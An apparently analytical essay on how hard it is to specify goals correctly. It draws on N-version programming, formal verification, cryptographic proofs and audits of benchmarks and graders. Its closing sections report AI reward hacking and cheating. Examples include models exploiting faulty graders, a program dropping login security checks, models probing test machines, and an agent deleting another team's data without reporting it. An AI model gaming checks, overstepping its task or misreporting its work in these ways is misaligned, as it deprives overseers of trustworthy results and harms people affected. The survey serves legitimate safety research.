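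For the most critical systems, testing cannot show how wrong it is to assume that separately written versions fail independently. US regulators interpret their standard for critical systems on airliners as no more than one failure in a billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such levels, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

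Two of the objections limit what the experiment can support. The programmers were students, and 21 of the 26 who answered a questionnaire had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience shared failures with a student who had none, but that is only one person. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Large systems have many faults in the connections between their parts, and Knight and Leveson accepted that their results apply only to small pieces of such systems. The experiment is good evidence that people working separately make some of the same mistakes, but the tenfold excess of joint failures was measured on one problem and should not be carried over to goal specifications.

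### The same experiment with AI programmers

Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI agents built on 23 models and asked each agent for a program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 admission tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

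| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs admitted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 (22%) | 27 (56%) |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Average failures per program | about 700 | 387 |
| Joint failures expected if independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of a three-program vote | about 40 | 131 |

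The two experiments generated their random inputs differently, so their failure counts are only roughly comparable. The average agent made fewer errors than the average student, but Jones notes that later experiments with people also had much lower error rates than the 1986 experiment.

Voting cut the students' average failures by a factor of about 17, but the agents' by a factor of only three. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. About two thirds of the groups never failed. The rest failed on 416 inputs on average and none failed on more than 419, which suggests that nearly all of them failed on the same inputs for the same reason.

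The reason was that many of the agents' programs calculated the wrong circle. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, a program has to find the smallest circle that contains them, but these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. Suppose two points are two metres apart and the third is halfway between them, ten centimetres off the line that joins them. All three fit in a circle with a radius of one metre, but the circle through all three has a radius of about five metres, so the program wrongly determines that they don't fit.

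This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in agents from several companies. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, both failed on exactly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but the circle mistake looks more like bad geometry than a response to unclear wording. It was also avoidable, since none of the admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed.

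Results from one specification may not apply to others. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then compared the remaining programs in pairs. On average, 66% of pairs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than chance would explain. For unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed, the figure was 72%.

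They also compared the gain from voting with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time and a vote among five programs 91%, which is 44% of the improvement that independence would have brought. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of that improvement. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. The best pair of models was right 97% of the time, but one of the two models alone was right 98% of the time.

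Counting the different ways programs fail can overstate how many different mistakes their programmers made. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but when Nogueira and colleagues read the code, they found that most shared one root cause. These programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged within it.

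These results may not hold for the best current models. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, and the stronger models in their sample had more distinctive failures. They also left out problems that nearly all or nearly none of the programs solved, so their figures describe tasks of medium difficulty. On the other hand, contest problems are short and precise, with a single correct answer, and vaguer tasks give programmers more opportunities to share a wrong assumption.

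The missile specification did contain one ambiguity that affected the agents. It did not specify whether a program should compare the angle between three points with a threshold just below 180°, or the angle on the other side with a threshold just above it. As with the cosines in 1986, the choice matters only because of limited precision. Programs from one of Google's models used a different comparison from the reference program and got a different answer in very close cases. The 200 tests they had passed did not reveal the ambiguity.

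### Fifty-two programmers and a speed limit

Choices like this are much more common when the specification is an ordinary human rule. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a 2013 paper by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti, describes an experiment in which 52 programmers were asked to automate the enforcement of speed limits, one of the simplest rules in law. The programmers worked separately, according to a post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre. Each program had to issue tickets by comparing the speed limits with speeds that a sensor had recorded in a car during an hour-long commute.

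Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes an experiment in which three groups implemented speed-limit enforcement. One group had to enforce the letter of the law and another its intent, while the third received a detailed specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had reviewed. Everyone had exact figures for the speed and the limit, so measurement error could not cause disagreement. Yet the number of tickets for the same drive ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

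A passage from the paper, quoted on Slashdot, helps explain the range. A police officer who stops a speeding driver writes one ticket, but a sensor takes readings continuously, and the law does not specify whether a run of readings above the limit is one offence or many. If a sensor takes a reading every second, ten minutes of speeding could mean one ticket or 600. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reported that the programmers also had to decide whether to tolerate speeds slightly over the limit. Police officers had always settled such questions without anyone writing down the answers.

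The detailed specification reduced the differences between programs in its group but did not eliminate them, and it could not guarantee good answers. If the reviewers had chosen an absurd tolerance, the programs would have agreed more closely, but their results would all have been absurd. The missile experiments had a reference program to define the right answer, whereas the only standard here was people's judgement of the outcome. The researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who said she would if she could build in a back door for herself.

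This is a failure of validation, which makes the speed-limit experiment a closer parallel to goal specification than the missile experiments are. But it is weaker evidence in another way, because the programmers had no legal training and could not ask a legislator what the rule meant. Expertise may not remove the problem, though. *Cod(e)ifying The Law* (2022) describes a study in which experts in law and computer science had the task of turning a statute into a tool for advising the public. In the preliminary results, the participants again varied considerably in how they understood the task.

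In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) applies the speed-limit result to AI goals. He proposes giving an AI both rules and legal standards, such as a financial adviser's duty to act in a client's interest, because a standard comes with context that helps to interpret it in situations nobody listed. In a test based on US court opinions, a language model from 2020 applied this duty correctly 27% of the time, and OpenAI's latest model in early 2023 did so 78% of the time. A model that understands a standard well could fill many of the gaps that the 52 programmers filled badly. But if thousands of copies of one model share a wrong interpretation, they will all be wrong in the same cases.

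### Disagreement as a warning

Comparing versions is still useful when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s that each ran a pair of programs and compared their outputs. If the outputs of the two programs controlling the flaps and slats on an Airbus A310 differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg, Sweden, a disagreement turned the signals red. Neither system had to determine which program was right, because each had a safe state to fall back on.

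Engineers can use the same method on a specification before anyone writes code from it. Knight and Leveson cite a project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues, who started from two independently written specifications, checked mathematically whether they were consistent, and repaired the faults this exposed. This works well only if the specifications are independent in substance. In an experiment by Kelly and Avižienis, one person wrote all three specifications, each in a different language, and Knight and Leveson regarded these as independent only in syntax.

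Developers of a powerful AI could similarly ask several groups to write its goal specification and look for situations in which the versions would lead to different behaviour. This comparison would expose many ambiguities. For example, the 52 programmers could have discovered the question about continuous speeding in minutes by comparing their ticket counts. But the comparison would not expose a situation that every group had overlooked. If NASA had hired three teams to program each of Lutz and Mikulski's seven spacecraft from the same requirements, NASA would probably still have lacked the 11 requirements that nobody had thought to write.

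The choice of checkers therefore matters more than their number. If developers use AI to review a goal specification, copies of one model are the easiest reviewers to add but, judging by Nogueira and colleagues' figures, would catch the fewest additional errors.

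## What formal proof removes and what it leaves

Reviewers and tests catch only the mistakes they happen to reach. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a program meets its specification on every possible input. Verified programs are therefore the best counterexamples to the argument's first premise, that large software systems contain defects when people first run them. They matter less to the second premise, because the proof doesn't show that the specification itself is correct.

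### A valid proof of a useless program

Suppose a programmer wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers from smallest to largest. The first step is to write the specification in mathematical notation. For an output list *b* with *n* items, the programmer writes

*b*₁ ≤ *b*₂ ≤ … ≤ *b*ₙ.

Next, the programmer writes the routine in a language whose instructions have exact mathematical definitions, so that a tool can turn the code into statements about what happens to the list. A person or a program then constructs a proof that the output satisfies the specification for every input. Finally, a proof checker checks whether every step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

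Suppose the routine replaces every number with zero. Given 3, 1, 3, it returns 0, 0, 0. The proof is one line long: every item is 0, and 0 ≤ 0, so no item is larger than the next. The checker correctly accepts the proof, because the specification requires only that the output be in order. The programmer forgot to specify that the output must also contain the same items as the input.

The repair is also easy to get wrong. If the programmer adds a requirement that every output item occur in the input, a routine that returns 3, 3, 3 passes. If the programmer then also requires every input item to occur in the output and the two lists to have the same length, 1, 1, 3 still passes. The specification has to require each value to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. Sorting is among the best understood tasks in computing, yet a reader who sees only the finished proof would have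 no reason to suspect any of the three faulty versions.

### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel is the part with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a defect there can undermine everything else on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described in *seL4* what they believed was the first proof of correctness for a complete general-purpose kernel. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code. The team wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel does and a more detailed one of how it does it. They then proved that the C code follows the detailed specification and that the detailed specification follows the abstract one.

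The proof is 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years.

Before the main verification of the C code began, student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 defects in it. Verification found another 144, so nine tenths of the known defects had survived ordinary use. The total is about 18 defects per thousand lines of code, within the range McConnell gives for Microsoft's in-house testing, so the code was not unusually clean to begin with. Many of the defects were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification, and they were often serious enough to crash the kernel or make it insecure.

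The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a case where the verified code fails to meet its specification since the team finished the proof in 2009. At the median density in Shah and colleagues' survey, a program of this size would have had about 37 defects after release. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, so a lack of scrutiny alone is unlikely to explain the verified code's clean record.

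seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof leaves out. The list includes about 340 lines of assembly code on one family of processors, about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the hardware itself. A separate proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels that appear in the mathematical model of the hardware, and the project knows of others, such as the time an operation takes.

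The specification was not right on the first try either. While proving that the abstract and detailed specifications agreed, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract one and 200 to the detailed one. Roughly half of these changes related to mistakes in the algorithms or design, such as missing checks on user input. This is some of the most direct evidence for the argument about AI, because experts writing a precise specification for a small and familiar kind of program still needed hundreds of corrections. It also shows that attempting a proof is a good way to find such mistakes where the two specifications disagree.

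Klein and colleagues accept that their proof does not guarantee that the kernel behaves as its users expect. They argue that people can check the abstract specification more easily than the C code, because it uses simpler concepts and is a third of the size when both are written in the same notation. This advantage is real, but it depends on the reader knowing what a kernel should do.

Proof can also make a specification harder to correct. One late change to seL4 affected less than 5% of the code but broke many of the facts the proof relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort. If the team had discovered at that stage that they had basically misunderstood users' needs, they would have had a strong reason not to fix the mistake.

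### Defects at the edges of a proof

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built a tool that generates random C programs. They ran each program through several compilers and looked for results that differed. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

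CompCert is a compiler whose developers had proved that most stages of its translation preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues found six mistranslations in the first stage, which nobody had verified. In one, the compiler got the wrong answer when comparing −1 with a number that was 0 or 1. Two other bugs arose because CompCert's mathematical description of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The developers had assumed that a later tool would catch any number that was too large, and it did.

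CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the first stage. Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no mistranslations in the early 2011 version. They found mistranslations in every other compiler they tested.

They also never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, and suggest that this is because compilers represent programs internally in very different ways. The excess of joint failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, where separate programmers made the same mistakes, therefore does not carry over to every kind of software.

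Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems in which several servers keep copies of the same data. The hard part of such a system is the protocol, the rules that keep the servers in agreement when messages go missing or a machine crashes. The researchers searched for more than eight months and found 16 bugs, but none in the verified protocols.

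Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. One server, for example, crashed if a request arrived in two pieces, because its developers had assumed that a single read would return the whole request. Another three were in the verification tools. One of these tools reported success for any program if the proving program crashed, even for a program that asserted something false.

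The remaining two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet, a system from Microsoft researchers, carried out repeated requests only once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. A bank running such a program could pay the same bill twice. The sorting specification had a similar gap, since it did not require the output to contain each repeated item the right number of times.

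IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission. The specification was supposed to guarantee linearizability, which, as they understood the term, did not include carrying out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues thought most users would expect it to. The two groups of specialists understood even a technical term with a published definition slightly differently, and there is far less agreement on the meaning of terms such as "harm" and "consent".

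Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used, unverified systems. Only 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols, while 390 were in management tools or in data storage on individual machines. So proof can eliminate the subtlest mistakes in a system without covering most of the places where mistakes occur.

### Security proofs that failed

Cryptographers have spent decades trying to prove that a system will withstand a clever opponent, which is closer to the problem of a powerful AI than proving that a kernel meets its specification. Wei Dai commented before 2012 that such proofs often turn out to be wrong, and the record since then supports him. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) lists ten important security proofs in which other researchers later found errors. Going by publication dates, these errors took a median of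 about seven and a half years to expose. The paper also cites dozens of less prominent cases.

The list of flawed proofs doesn't include the number that held up, so it can't provide a failure rate. In some cases, other researchers repaired the proof and the system was never in danger, but other systems were vulnerable. OCB2, an encryption method published in 2004 with a proof of security, became an international standard in 2009, and in 2018 researchers published practical attacks on it.

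People wrote and read nearly all of these proofs without a proof checker. Koblitz and Menezes blame the errors largely on haste, since conferences set strict deadlines and do not expect reviewers to read the appendices where the proofs usually appear. A proof checker would have caught many of the errors, but it would not have helped with Bluetooth.

When two Bluetooth devices pair, they exchange the *x* and *y* coordinates of points on a curve and use them to calculate a secret key. Both devices then display a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009 the cryptographer Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this method was secure. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke it on every implementation of Bluetooth. An attacker between the two devices could replace both *y* coordinates with zero. The six-digit number depended only on the *x* coordinates,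 so the displays still matched, and in a quarter of attempts the devices shared a key the attacker knew.

Lindell's proof treated each point as a single object, and the six-digit number in the proof depended on the whole point. In that version of the protocol, the owner would almost always have noticed the attack. The proof described a slightly different system from the one in people's phones, and a proof checker cannot detect that difference.

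A proof can also lead people to remove a safeguard. Hugo Krawczyk designed a faster variant of an existing method for agreeing on cryptographic keys. He left out a check that the original designers had added to prevent a known attack, because his proof did not seem to need it. The proof contained errors, and the attack worked against some versions of the new method. Developers who believed they had proved a powerful AI safe could similarly be tempted to cut back on monitoring or on the means of shutting it down.

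### When AI writes the proofs

Verification used to take so much work that it was practical only for small and critical programs. Language models are quickly changing that, partly because a proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a model's faulty attempts do no harm.

*My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, a set of slides from May 2026, describes how Kim Morrison, a developer of the proof checker Lean, used Anthropic's Claude Code to build a file compression library called lean-zip in about two months. The slides give the library's main theorem, which is that compressing any data up to about a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns exactly the original. A later test with 105 million runs on automatically generated inputs found bugs only in software that Lean programs rely on when they run and in a part of the library that nobody had verified.

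The theorem says that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A library that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it, so anyone who wants smaller files has to add that requirement separately.

Companies have begun to verify code they already use. According to Lean (2026), Amazon runs a verified program that adds random noise to data to protect people's privacy, and Microsoft is verifying its main cryptographic library in the form its engineers wrote it. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a process that translates cryptographic code into Lean and uses AI systems to help prove it correct.

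In *AI for software engineering*, Meyer (2025) argues that AI-written code needs this kind of check, because a language model produces the most likely program, which often looks right but is wrong. Verification can establish whether the program meets its specification, and AI can help write both. But Meyer, who has worked on specification for decades, does not expect AI to make specification easy. He regards instructing an AI as a form of requirements engineering, and considers it practically impossible to get either a formal specification or the program right on the first try. In his account, people specify a little, write a little code, attempt a proof, and correct whichever part was wrong. This supports premise 2 and shows how much verification relies on the repeated attempts that premise 4 rules out after a critical try.

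Meyer adds that human programmers use common sense to quietly repair slightly wrong requirements. Current models also do some of this when given instructions in English. An AI whose only task is to satisfy a theorem has less reason to do so, because any program that satisfies the theorem counts as a success. The AI might even weaken the theorem. Axiom, a company whose AI agents write proofs about cryptographic software, runs separate checks on the theorems to prevent its agents from gaming them.

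Proof checkers can also have defects. In July 2026, the Lean project fixed a flaw in the core of its proof checker that a malicious program could have used to get a false theorem accepted (Lean, 2026). Patrick Hulin found the flaw with the help of an OpenAI model. The practical danger was small because the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs was not vulnerable, but a very capable AI with something to gain from a false proof would look for such flaws.

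### Checking the specification

Recent disputes are mostly about what a proof covers. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries whose developers had advertised them as formally verified. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused real decryption failures in part of the messaging service Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant and an incorrect definition of multiplication. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) adds that the tool that translates code for verification can distort the code's meaning, in which case the proof is about a different program.

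In February, Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen, the company behind the larger of the libraries, wrote that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. Kobeissi's paper, last revised in June, contradicts this. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) also describes an older library, HACL*, with 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified code that went with it.

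Two known specification errors in nine years is a very good record, but a cryptographic specification restates a published standard, which comes with worked examples that any correct program must reproduce. No such standard exists for what people want from a powerful AI, so there would be much less to check its goal specification against.

As a partial substitute, Fonseca and colleagues suggest breaking the program on purpose to see whether the proof still succeeds. In the sorting example, a tester would replace the routine with one that returns only zeros, and the proof would still succeed, exposing the gap in the specification. Their tool made random changes to IronFleet's code. In the easiest of three cases, it needed an average of 18 attempts to disable the handling of repeated requests and still pass verification. In the hardest, it needed about 8,000. AI should make this kind of search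 far easier.

The method works only for behaviour that somebody has already thought of. IronFleet's code handled repeated requests, so the tool could switch that feature off and show that the specification did not require it. The 11 requirements missing from the spacecraft that Lutz and Mikulski studied were missing from the software too, so the tool would have had nothing to switch off. Fonseca and colleagues also recommend proving consequences of a specification and judging whether they are acceptable, preferably with people who did not write it. That could expose such a gap, but only if somebody asks about the right situation.

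### Whether anyone can specify harm

Some researchers hope to extend proof from programs to what an AI does in the world. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed an approach they called "guaranteed safe AI". It requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. Assuming the world model is accurate, a verifier then has to prove that the AI will stay within the specification, or at least put a limit on the probability that it won't.

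A safety specification does not have to capture everything people value. One of the theorems about seL4 is that a program cannot change data it has no permission to change, which prevents a great deal of harm without requiring a definition of harm. Developers might similarly prove that an AI cannot reach a network, or that an incubator's heater never stays on above a certain air temperature. They can also make prohibitions broader than necessary, because a slightly overbroad prohibition usually just makes the AI less useful, while a slightly wrong goal may lead a powerful AI to pursue the wrong thing.

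Formal proof works best for harms that depend on something a computer can measure or control. It is much harder once an AI has to deal with people. A message that gives a patient good advice and one that talks the patient out of treatment are both permitted strings of text, and they differ in what the patient then does. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, write that it appears impossible to state the difference between right and wrong behaviour formally without listing every case. They compare the problem to writing laws without loopholes when people with enough at stake will work hard to find them. Bengio raises this objection even though he helped to propose guaranteed safe AI.

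A rule against causing deaths is hard to specify, even if death is easier to define than wrongdoing. A specification that forbids the AI to cause any deaths would rule out recommending a vaccine that saves thousands of people and kills one, while one that permits some deaths has to define which. Either specification also has to define "cause", and courts and philosophers still disagree on what that means.

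The world model is a separate difficulty. The seL4 project acknowledges that every proof about a real system rests on assumptions about the physical world that people have to check by other means. For a kernel, these assumptions concern a few pieces of hardware, but for an AI that acts in society they would also cover human biology and behaviour. If the model were wrong about either, the proof would still be valid but its guarantee would be worthless, as with Bluetooth. The AI might also favour plans that exploit such errors, because a plan that is dangerous only in ways the model leaves out would pass the verifier.

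Bengio and colleagues propose a different kind of safeguard, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. Like the tools Karnofsky wanted in 2012, it would not act itself. Before another AI acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause various harms, and the system would block the action if the risk was too high. Its developers would not need a formal definition of harm, because the Scientist AI would draw on what it had learned about the world. They would give up certainty, since an estimate can be wrong, but a good estimate could cover a case that nobody had listed.

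Developers could combine the two approaches by proving that no action can bypass the safeguard and using the Scientist AI to judge which actions are harmful. The proof would resemble what the seL4 team has already done. The judgements would still depend on whether the Scientist AI's concept of harm matched people's, including in untested situations.

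## Recorded errors in the goals given to AI systems

AI developers already set goals for learning systems, and researchers have begun to count how often developers specify those goals incorrectly. These counts bear more directly on the argument's second premise than the record of rocket or kernel software does, because the researchers check goal specifications. None of the counts involves a system powerful enough to make a mistake irreversible.

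Current language models learn partly by trial and error. A model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and an automatic grader checks whether it succeeded. Training then makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The grader is therefore a goal specification, although people disagree about whether a goal learned this way counts as "specified". For programming tasks, the grader is usually a set of tests that the model can't see. Developers use the same kind of tests in benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, and most audits of these tests so far have covered benchmarks.

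### Tests that accept wrong answers and reject right ones

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu, Jin and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. Seven had flaws in their grading, and seven had flaws in their tasks. One benchmark simulates an airline's service desk, where some customers ask for impossible things, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader counted an empty reply to these customers as a success. A program that did nothing therefore passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. On another benchmark, an agent could score 100% without completing any tasks.

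The coding benchmark SWE-bench and its successors have the longest record of attempted repairs. Each task gives a model a description of a problem in a real software project, and the model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the 500, chosen because a model had often failed them. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. Even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, about 16% of the 500 were seriously flawed after expert screening. One test tried to import a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other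 name failed.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The next day a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported that an audit of 100 of the benchmark's tasks had found many tests that barely checked the required behaviour. One set of tests came from a version of a program in which "is not one of" worked like "is one of", so only a wrong solution could pass. OpenAI later audited all 731 public tasks and withdrew its recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents working with a researcher judged 27% of the tasks broken, and experienced engineers judged 34% broken.

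*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair, on which 23 engineers spent 404 hours. The project corrected or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). That share overstates the number of serious flaws, because about half of the 480 had changes only to their grading files, often to stop irrelevant tests from running. Among the errors in instructions, omissions were far more common than contradictions. In 141 tasks the tests required something the instruction did not state, and in 15 the instruction contradicted the tests. Lutz and Mikulski saw the same pattern in the spacecraft they studied.

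The project gave each rewritten instruction to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, and kept the new wording only if that engineer's program passed the hidden tests. This is a much better check than rereading, but it can't show that the tests will reject wrong solutions. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had an AI model try to write programs that would pass the repaired benchmark's tests without solving the problem. The model succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

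The number of flaws that an audit finds also depends on the auditor. Rajan gave two models the same challenge on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, counting a success only if the program passed the tests and behaved differently from the correct solution. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22% of the tasks and the more recent Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 58%. The tests were the same for both, so the weaker model had missed flaws that were already there. Some were minor, since the stronger model's programs differed from the correct solution on an input mentioned in the task description in only 22% of the tasks. Still, developers who tested a goal specification on a weak system would probably underestimate how many of the specification's flaws a stronger system could exploit.

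Programmers wrote most of these tests to check one particular change to one project, not to define a goal, and benchmark builders reused them. But tests that people write to define a goal also let mistakes through. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) re-examined programs that human contestants had submitted to AtCoder, a programming contest site. The official tests had accepted 589 programs with bugs, across 74 of the 106 problems.

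*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an automated audit found major flaws in 5 of 198 questions in the science test GPQA Diamond, and in 137 of the 500 it checked in Humanity's Last Exam. *CodeAssay* (2026) corrected the tests for 135 programming tasks and regraded 1,890 programs. This changed 9% of the verdicts: 83 programs lost a pass and 87 gained one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used an automated check on 1,140 coding tasks and found that 48% had instructions with at least two reasonable readings.

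*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure for wrongly accepted work. It examined 4,487 attempts in which leading models had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks, three of them designed to avoid weak tests. For each attempt, an AI agent listed the requirements in the instruction and wrote new tests for any that the program seemed to violate. A new test counted only if the reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the instruction required the tested behaviour. By this standard, 34.4% of the attempts violated a requirement.

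As with defects in ordinary code, the rate is much lower if only serious errors count. Rajan examined 873 of the programs that researchers had used to train a coding model, each kept because it passed its tests. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct solution on an input that the task described. An AI reviewer judged most of these differences harmless, such as a change in the order of results, and considered 6.9% of the programs wrong. The figure for a second training set was 5.4%. No person checked these verdicts, but they are the nearest thing to a base rate for the mistakes that a grader lets into training. One of the wrong programs detected the test's random numbers and looked up the answers in a table it had prepared. Another dropped the security checks from a login system.

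### Rare errors that training finds

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. A grader that is wrong 7% of the time may therefore produce a model with a different error rate.

Suppose a grader accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *r* of right ones, and that these errors are random. A right answer earns the reward with probability 1 − *r*, and a wrong answer earns it with probability *a*. The average advantage of being right is the difference,

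*J* = 1 − *a* − *r*.

As long as *J* is above zero, training still favours right answers, only more slowly. If a grader rejects 40% of right answers and accepts 40% of wrong ones, *J* is 0.2. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a model trained with about that much noise scored 72% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76% for a model trained on correct verdicts. Models differ in how much noise they tolerate. Another model collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were wrong, even though *J* was higher, at 0.4.

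Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more damaging. Egashira and colleagues, also cited in the review, trained a model on arithmetic with a grader that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model got 0.6% of answers right, compared with 85.6% when the grader was sound. When the same kind of flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues used a language model as the grader, and it tended to approve any answer with a thoughtful-sounding opening. By the end of training, 94% of the answers consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

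Adams's data on IBM products offer little comfort here, because training searches for whatever earns the reward, and a flaw that hardly ever matters at the start can end up determining almost everything the model does. This doesn't always happen. Gupta and Joshi also report a case in which weak tests raised the training score by about eight points while accuracy on other problems barely changed. A collapse as complete as "Thought Process:" is also easy to notice. Flaws that leave the model looking competent are more worrying, and better grading does not remove them entirely. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a panel of other graders rejected between 15% and 28% of the criteria that a strong grader newly credited during training.

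### How often models exploit a flaw

Researchers also measure how often finished models exploit a flaw in a task, which they call reward hacking or cheating. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. It covers 20 models in 25 scenarios and scores each model by the share of runs in which it cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example in which an agent told to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

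| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures of 0.8% and 62.8% each depend on how many of the tasks have a flaw within the model's reach and how often the model exploits it, so neither is the rate at which goal specifications fail. A model would cheat in 10% of runs if a fifth of the tasks had such a flaw and it exploited half of them, or if every task had one and it exploited one in ten. Gray Swan chose the scenarios to test for cheating, so they don't show how often ordinary instructions are flawed. However, all 20 models faced the same scenarios, so the differences between their rates must come from the models.

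That spread is some of the best evidence against premise 3, at least for present systems. Given the same defective instruction, one model cheated in more than half of its runs and another almost never did, presumably because the second had learned to do what people meant. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear link between a model's ability and its rate of cheating in cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* attributes much of the variation to how developers trained each model. But every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, and its measured rates are lower bounds because the monitoring program can miss cases. When AISI asked the models about their own attempts to cheat, the models described them as wrong less than half the time.

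Changing a few sentences in the instructions can also change how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated 33.0% of the time with the ordinary instructions and 8.5% of the time with the strictest, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But eight models still passed tasks by cheating, four cheated more under an added instruction than without one, and the most common method shifted from searching the web to probing the computers that ran the test. A rule against one shortcut can leave another open, as happened with the repaired sorting specifications.

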